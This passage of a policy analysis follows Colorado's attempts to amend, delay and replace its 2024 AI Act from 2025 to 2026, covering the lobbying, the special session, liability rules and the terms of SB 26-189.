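The sponsors blamed the technology industry. Rodriguez said at the hearing that "an industry that's never been regulated has fought this". He had told Colorado Politics that technology groups wanted to exclude deployers and remove employment from the law entirely. Some "agents of chaos", he said, simply wanted repeal. Titone argued that delay would let giant technology companies keep operating without substantial oversight.

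This explanation fits some of the opposition, but not the banks, hospitals, insurers and universities that also lobbied for changes, since few organizations are more used to regulation. Some of their unease may have come from the difference between the bill and Rodriguez's account of it. He told Colorado Politics that the attorney general could not pursue a company that found and fixed an unintentional problem, but the bill attached strict conditions to this defense, including the seven-day deadline.

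### Whether the bill eased the Act enough

Lawyers outside the dispute mostly thought the bill would have made compliance easier for companies. BCLP expected it to reduce the compliance burden materially, as did McDermott Will & Emery in *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, also thought the bill would scale the Act back significantly overall, but that deployers would "end up carrying more weight" than under the Act. If anything, he understates deployers' share, because he describes the "principal basis" test as limiting their obligations generally, when the notices would have stayed under the broader test.

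The bill's effect would have depended heavily on the company. A landlord with 300 employees that had a person check each application would have escaped most of the Act's duties. A national bank that automates millions of decisions would have been too large for the small-deployer exemption, would have owed longer notices, and could rarely have used a defense limited to violations affecting fewer than 1,000 people. TechNet and the bankers spoke for companies like the bank, so their objections are consistent with the law firms' overall view.

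When Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was an improvement, she replied that if the Colorado Technology Association's board had thought so, the association would have sought amendments instead of opposing it. The board may have been comparing the bill with a delay with no other changes, which the governor and the attorney general both favored. Almost any bill with new duties would have looked worse than that. Her answer is hard to read as a straightforward comparison with the 2024 Act, because the bill would have removed the Act's duty of care and delayed enforcement by another 11 months.

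Estimates of what typical companies would spend under each text would help a great deal in settling this. The figures business groups offered don't help much. Waller cited $275 million in credit card fraud in a year, and business leaders cited the technology sector's $106 billion share of the state's economy, but neither number measures the cost of a notice or an impact assessment.

### A divided industry or a late bill

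The lobbying records give Forseth some support. The Colorado Technology Association, T-Mobile and the business group Colorado Concern opposed the bill. TechNet, Google, Amazon, Salesforce and the Colorado Chamber wanted to amend it, and the insurer Cigna supported it. Verizon had one lobbyist registered as opposing the bill and a separate firm registered as seeking to amend it. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce was registered as seeking amendments but testified against the bill.

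These labels show that companies disagreed about tactics, though. "Amending" can mean anything from a minor wording change to removing most of the bill's substance. TechNet, the Chamber and the Colorado Technology Association had presented joint proposals in December, and The Sum & Substance reports that Barko worked closely with the other two groups on changes to the bill. There was probably a deeper division between companies that build AI systems and companies that buy them, because each has reason to want the other to bear the legal duties. The amendments each company requested in March and April would show whether that division blocked a deal.

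The complaint that the bill came too late is true for most people, who had a week to read its 36 pages. It is much weaker coming from the groups in the negotiations. Rodriguez said they had met with him twice a week early in the session and three times a week as he neared a draft. At the hearing, he said he had realized "a couple of weeks ago" that the bill was not reaching a consensus. That would have been around April 21, a week before he introduced it. The remark comes from the Chamber's site, but it fits what Rodriguez told Colorado Politics in April, that he made "an executive decision" about what to introduce because the sides could not agree on the last pieces.

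The bill was late largely because the talks had already failed, but the delay also did harm. With another month, a committee could probably have fixed the card-fraud problem and the drafting errors, and heard from the schools. A month would have been much less likely to settle who should do impact assessments or whether applicants could appeal, since the task force had failed to settle the question of appeals after five months of meetings.

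### More time for a deal, or for repeal

Polis and Weiser thought a delay to January 2027 would let the parties agree on a balanced law. Representative William Lindstedt made the same case in the House, saying that "cooler heads must prevail" and that people could lose their jobs if lawmakers got the rules wrong. But Titone said that if lawmakers kept giving companies more time, "they're going to try to repeal the law", according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). She thought keeping the February date would make everyone work harder on a compromise.

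Decent evidence supported her suspicion. Leach had asked for a year to decide whether to "implement, revise, or repeal" the Act, and Rodriguez had met opponents who wanted only repeal. Titone also complained that industry leaders started calling legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez killed his bill. If that is true, they had probably been counting on a delay, which would have given them little reason to compromise.

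Companies could also hope that Congress would block enforcement of the law. Consumer Reports and its allies wrote in July that technology groups were lobbying for a ten-year block on enforcing state laws like Colorado's. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, Polis publicly supported such a moratorium while Weiser opposed it. Both men had signed the same letter in May, but a delay would have served a different purpose for each.

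According to The Colorado Sun (2025), Rodriguez told reporters after the session that the difficulty had been balancing business and innovation against transparency and consumer protection. "I don't think that extending the date would've changed any of that", he said. Three days earlier he had proposed a delay himself, but of only ten weeks, which would have kept most of the pressure on. He also expected to be "in a much better place" by the next session or a special one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that time made no difference, unless he meant that more talks would help but a later deadline would not.

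The best test of these predictions would be what business groups did once they had a delay. They got one in August, when another round of talks collapsed, according to The Colorado Sun. A Senate committee also killed a Republican repeal bill that month, listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). The deal that Polis and Weiser had hoped for came in May 2026, but it scrapped much of the Act. Rodriguez blamed "massive amounts of money", according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

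## The August 2025 special session, the delay, and the law that replaced the Act

On August 6, 2025, Polis signed an executive order calling the legislature back for a special session, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). The session's main purpose was to close a budget gap that the new federal tax law had opened. The Colorado Sun (2025) put the gap at $750 million, and Axios' *Colorado's special session ends in acrimony over AI, harassment claim* put it at $1 billion. In Colorado, the governor chooses the subjects of a special session, and Polis included the AI Act.

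The governor's reasons were partly financial. In his call, he asked for changes to "reduce the fiscal and negative economic impact" of the Act, and for lawmakers to consider allowing more time (Andrews, 2025, *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*). Public bodies use these systems too, and *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* (Wilson) reports that Aurora Public Schools had told Representative Michael Carter, who also sits on its board, that complying would cost $1.5 million.

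But costs like that were tiny next to the budget gap, and timing was probably the better reason to take up the Act in the special session. The next regular session would open less than three weeks before the Act took effect, and Polis mentioned this short timeline. Rodriguez would rather have spent the summer negotiating and brought a bill in January. "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session," he told The Colorado Sun.

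### The four bills

Senator Mark Baisley's SB 25B-008, the simplest bill, would have repealed the Act and affirmed that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a company uses. According to Colorado General Assembly records, a Senate committee rejected it 3 to 2 on August 21, the first day of the session, after a presentation of about ten minutes.

HB 25B-1008, from Carter and William Lindstedt, would have kept little more of the Act. According to Wilson, its two main provisions would have required companies to tell people when they were interacting with AI and applied the state's anti-discrimination law to the use of AI. In *Colorado's AI Act*, a lawyer's account that strongly favors the Act, Simon calls this bill a near-total repeal. Simon describes HB 25B-1009 as keeping the Act but limiting it to employment and public safety, with delays and new exemptions.

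Rodriguez's own bill, SB 25B-004, which he called the "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act", rewrote the 2024 Act around disclosure. Titone and Jennifer Bacon sponsored it in the House. As amended in its first committee on August 21, *Senate Bill 25B-004* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) had no duty of care, no impact assessments by deployers, no appeal to a person and no cure period. It covered any system whose output was a "contributing factor" in a decision about work, housing, credit or the other subjects in the 2024 Act. That test is at least as broad as the 2024 Act's "substantial factor".

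Before the decision, the deployer would have had to name the software, its version and its developer, and say at what stage it would be used. Within 30 days after the decision, the deployer would have had to list the kinds and sources of personal data the system used, and the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the output. People could then have seen their data and corrected mistakes. Simon writes that the list of 20 was for people who received an adverse decision, but the bill had no such limit. A lender that scored 10,000 applicants would have had to provide 10,000 lists, including one for each applicant it approved.

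The bill dealt with the bankers' complaint from May by excluding individual card and account transactions, along with banks' anti-fraud tools. The Colorado Bankers Association took a neutral position at the hearing.

That hearing drew more support than the one in May, when nobody testified for SB 25-318. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 witnesses in support, including the AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports. Another 14 wanted amendments, including TechNet, the Colorado Chamber, the Colorado Technology Association and two offices of the governor's administration. Three opposed the bill and two were neutral. The committee approved it 4 to 3, with all the Republicans voting against it.

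### Who would pay

Although this bill dropped many duties, consumer groups had a good reason to prefer it, because it would have made developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable" when using a system led to a violation of law.

Suppose a court finds that an employer's screening software discriminated against an applicant, awards her $100,000, and holds the employer 80% at fault and the developer 20%. Under Colorado's usual rule, each pays its own share, so the employer owes $80,000 and the developer $20,000. If the employer has gone bankrupt, she gets only $20,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all $100,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover $80,000 from the employer. She can't collect twice. If one company can't pay, the other bears the loss instead of the victim.

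Under the bill, a developer could avoid this liability only by showing that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken every reasonable step to prevent the misuse. The developer also had to show that it either could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse or had specifically forbidden it. If the employer in the example had used the software as the developer intended, the developer could have owed the full amount despite being only 20% at fault.

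The argument for this is that developers are often the only ones who can test a model properly, and they would test more carefully if they might have to pay. It would also have discouraged them from selling to customers they did not trust. The argument against is that a developer with thousands of customers can't watch how each one makes decisions, and a small developer might not survive one large judgment. Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go, so a lot depended on the exception.

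### The deal of August 24

Rodriguez's bill stalled on Friday, August 22, while the House Appropriations Committee stripped HB 25B-1008 down to a delay until October 2026. Titone proposed May 2026 instead and lost 3 to 8, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). She argued that negotiators with too much slack "cut the rope and run away", Wilson reported.

By Sunday night, leading Democrats were telling colleagues that they had the framework of an agreement. Wilson reported in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* that it would have simplified the disclosures, kept the right to correct data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. Simon adds that Rodriguez gave up the list of 20 characteristics and offered a three-month delay. The agreement fell apart on Monday morning.

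Those involved agree that liability was the main problem but disagree about who was at fault. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Titone also blamed the large technology companies. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said only that the proposed deal "fell short".

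Simon, who otherwise sides with Rodriguez, gives a different sequence. He writes that Rodriguez removed the developers' exception during the Senate debate, which left them with exposure they would not accept, and that Rodriguez later offered to drop the liability amendment but was too late. Plural's legislative tracking page, *SB 25B-004* (2025), lists floor amendments that Sunday but does not describe them, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Simon's account.

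If Simon is right that the terms had changed, it is unfair to say that the industry walked away from a settled deal. There may never have been a complete deal anyway, since The Colorado Sun reported that only "some in the tech industry" had joined the tentative agreement. Rodriguez's claim that business supported the deal is also hard to reconcile with the response of Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber, who thanked him afterward for not "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process".

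An Axios Denver count, which Simon quotes, found that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill. Simon later attributes all the lobbyists to the industry, but the count as he quotes it doesn't show which side the companies and organizations were on.

### The delay to June 30

On Monday, Rodriguez replaced the rewrite with a new start date of June 30, 2026, for the 2024 Act. Titone took her name off the bill that night, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road". The final act lists Bacon among its sponsors but not Titone.

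National Law Review reported that the House first voted for a delay to October 1, 2026, and then accepted the Senate's date. The title of Rodriguez's bill may explain why the House gave up the October date. The title had limited the bill from the start to measures "effective no later than June 30, 2026". Under the state's rule on bill titles, that wording probably ruled out a longer delay in this bill.

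The House passed the bill 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3, by Wilson's count. Both chambers finished on August 26 and Polis signed it on August 28, according to Plural, which takes its data from the legislature's website. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) gives the same signing date.

Simon called this a defeat for the industry because the Act's duties had not changed and the sponsors had already offered a delay nearly as long. He also predicted that wholesale changes would become "practically impossible" as the new deadline approached. He was wrong, and the two extra months mattered more than he thought. A May 1 start would have fallen during the 2026 session, but June 30 came after it, so both sides could negotiate until the last week.

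### The working group and SB 26-189

Polis then convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, which met for about six months, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. On March 17, 2026, the group published a full draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. The draft is labeled "Version: KILO", which suggests it was the eleventh version.

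Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. The bill included most of the group's proposals, according to Rice's *SB 189*, a comparison for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. One of Rodriguez's additions required companies exempt from the state's privacy law to let people correct their data.

On May 5, exactly a year after it killed SB 25-318, the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee approved the new bill 5 to 0. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7, and the House passed it 57 to 6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, and Polis signed the bill on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), though the Future of Privacy Forum gives May 15. The sponsors included Baisley, who had tried to repeal the Act; Carter and Lindstedt, who had wanted a longer delay; and Titone, who had fought any long delay.

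Rodriguez introduced this bill almost as late in the session as the 2025 one, but the short time was much less of a problem because the main parties had already seen a draft and largely accepted it.

The table compares the four texts. The column for SB 25B-004 shows the bill as it stood after its first committee hearing, which was held the day it was introduced.

| | 2024 Act | 2025 bill | SB 25B-004 | SB 26-189 |
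|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | AI output assists a decision and could change it | Same test for notices; for most other deployer duties, no meaningful human involvement | AI output is a contributing factor | AI output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Duty of care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, by deployers | By deployers, if no meaningful human involvement | None by deployers; developers analyze legal risks | None |
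| Explanation | Principal reasons for an adverse decision | Main reasons for an adverse decision | Data used and up to 20 influential characteristics, after any decision | AI's role in an adverse decision; data details on request |
| Appeal to a person | Where technically feasible | In limited cases | No | Where commercially reasonable |
| Cure | Defense if the company finds and fixes the violation | Similar defense, with a seven-day limit and other conditions | None | Usually 60 days after notice, until 2030 |
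| Liability for discrimination | Existing law, plus the duty of care | Existing law | Joint and several, with an exception for misuse | Divided by relative fault |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) would still cover the employer from the first section, whose software ranks 300 applicants, because it lists ranking among the ways a system can affect an outcome. The employer could meet its first duty with a prominent notice on its job application page. It would then have 30 days to tell each of the 299 rejected applicants what part the software had played but, unlike under the 2024 Act, would not have to give the principal reasons for rejecting them.

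Any of them could ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. This is much stricter than the "meaningful consideration" in the 2025 bill. The weak point is the phrase "commercially reasonable", because an employer that gets 200 requests for a job it has already filled will surely argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

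Without joint liability, the developer in the liability example would generally owe only its own $20,000. It would owe nothing under this law if the employer had used the software in a way the developer had not intended, documented, advertised or contracted for. But the law states that developers can be liable under state anti-discrimination law, and it voids contracts that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

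SB 26-189 is broader than the Act in some respects. It has no exemption for small deployers, so a firm with 20 employees owes the same notices as a national bank. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that it also drops the Act's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies. On the other hand, it excludes fraud prevention, treats insurers that follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms as compliant, and exempts most health care providers from most duties except in employment. Its list of subjects also omits legal services, which the three earlier texts covered.

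The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* reads the new law as covering hiring but not later decisions about employees. That isn't certain, because the law covers employment that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", which might be meant only to exclude independent contractors, and its definition of a consumer includes existing employees.

### Money, negotiation and the lawsuit

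Rodriguez blamed money for the loss of the original Act, but the Democrats' official account was more positive. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* quotes James Coleman, the Senate president and co-sponsor, as saying the bill reflected "years of work to find the right policy framework".

These explanations are compatible, since money can affect what people are willing to concede. But Rodriguez had given up much of the Act well before 2026. His own 2025 bill dropped the duty of care, and SB 25B-004 dropped deployers' impact assessments as well. Compared with that August bill, the industry's main gains in 2026 were the 60-day cure period, less detailed explanations and the end of joint liability, while consumers regained human review. Lobbying may well have forced the earlier concessions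 too, but the number of lobbyists doesn't measure their influence.

The governor's part was probably at least as important. He had wanted a simpler law since 2024, he could veto any bill, and the Future of Privacy Forum says his office drafted the new law.

In April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 Act in federal court on constitutional grounds. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily barred enforcement of the Act on April 27. Weiser had also said he would not enforce it until he finished writing its rules, Rice reports. The June 30 deadline therefore mattered much less by the time Rodriguez introduced his bill.

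The working group had published its draft in March, so the lawsuit can't explain most of the new law's contents, but it may help explain the lopsided votes. Supporters' best leverage had been that the Act would take effect if the talks failed, and they could no longer count on that. But the industry also had less to fear from failed talks, so it is hard to say which side the lawsuit pushed harder toward a deal.

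The effect of federal pressure is even harder to measure. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, cites a December 2025 executive order, a Justice Department task force on AI litigation and a March 2026 White House proposal, but notes that no enacted federal law overrode state AI rules. Federal law therefore did not force Colorado to change its Act, but the pressure probably made it less attractive to defend a law that no other state had copied.

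SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan confirmed in late November, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then. Weiser's office issued revised draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Business groups at the hearing sought more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC urged stronger rules. The October draft kept the January date, but the office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to the US Chamber of Commerce's response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).
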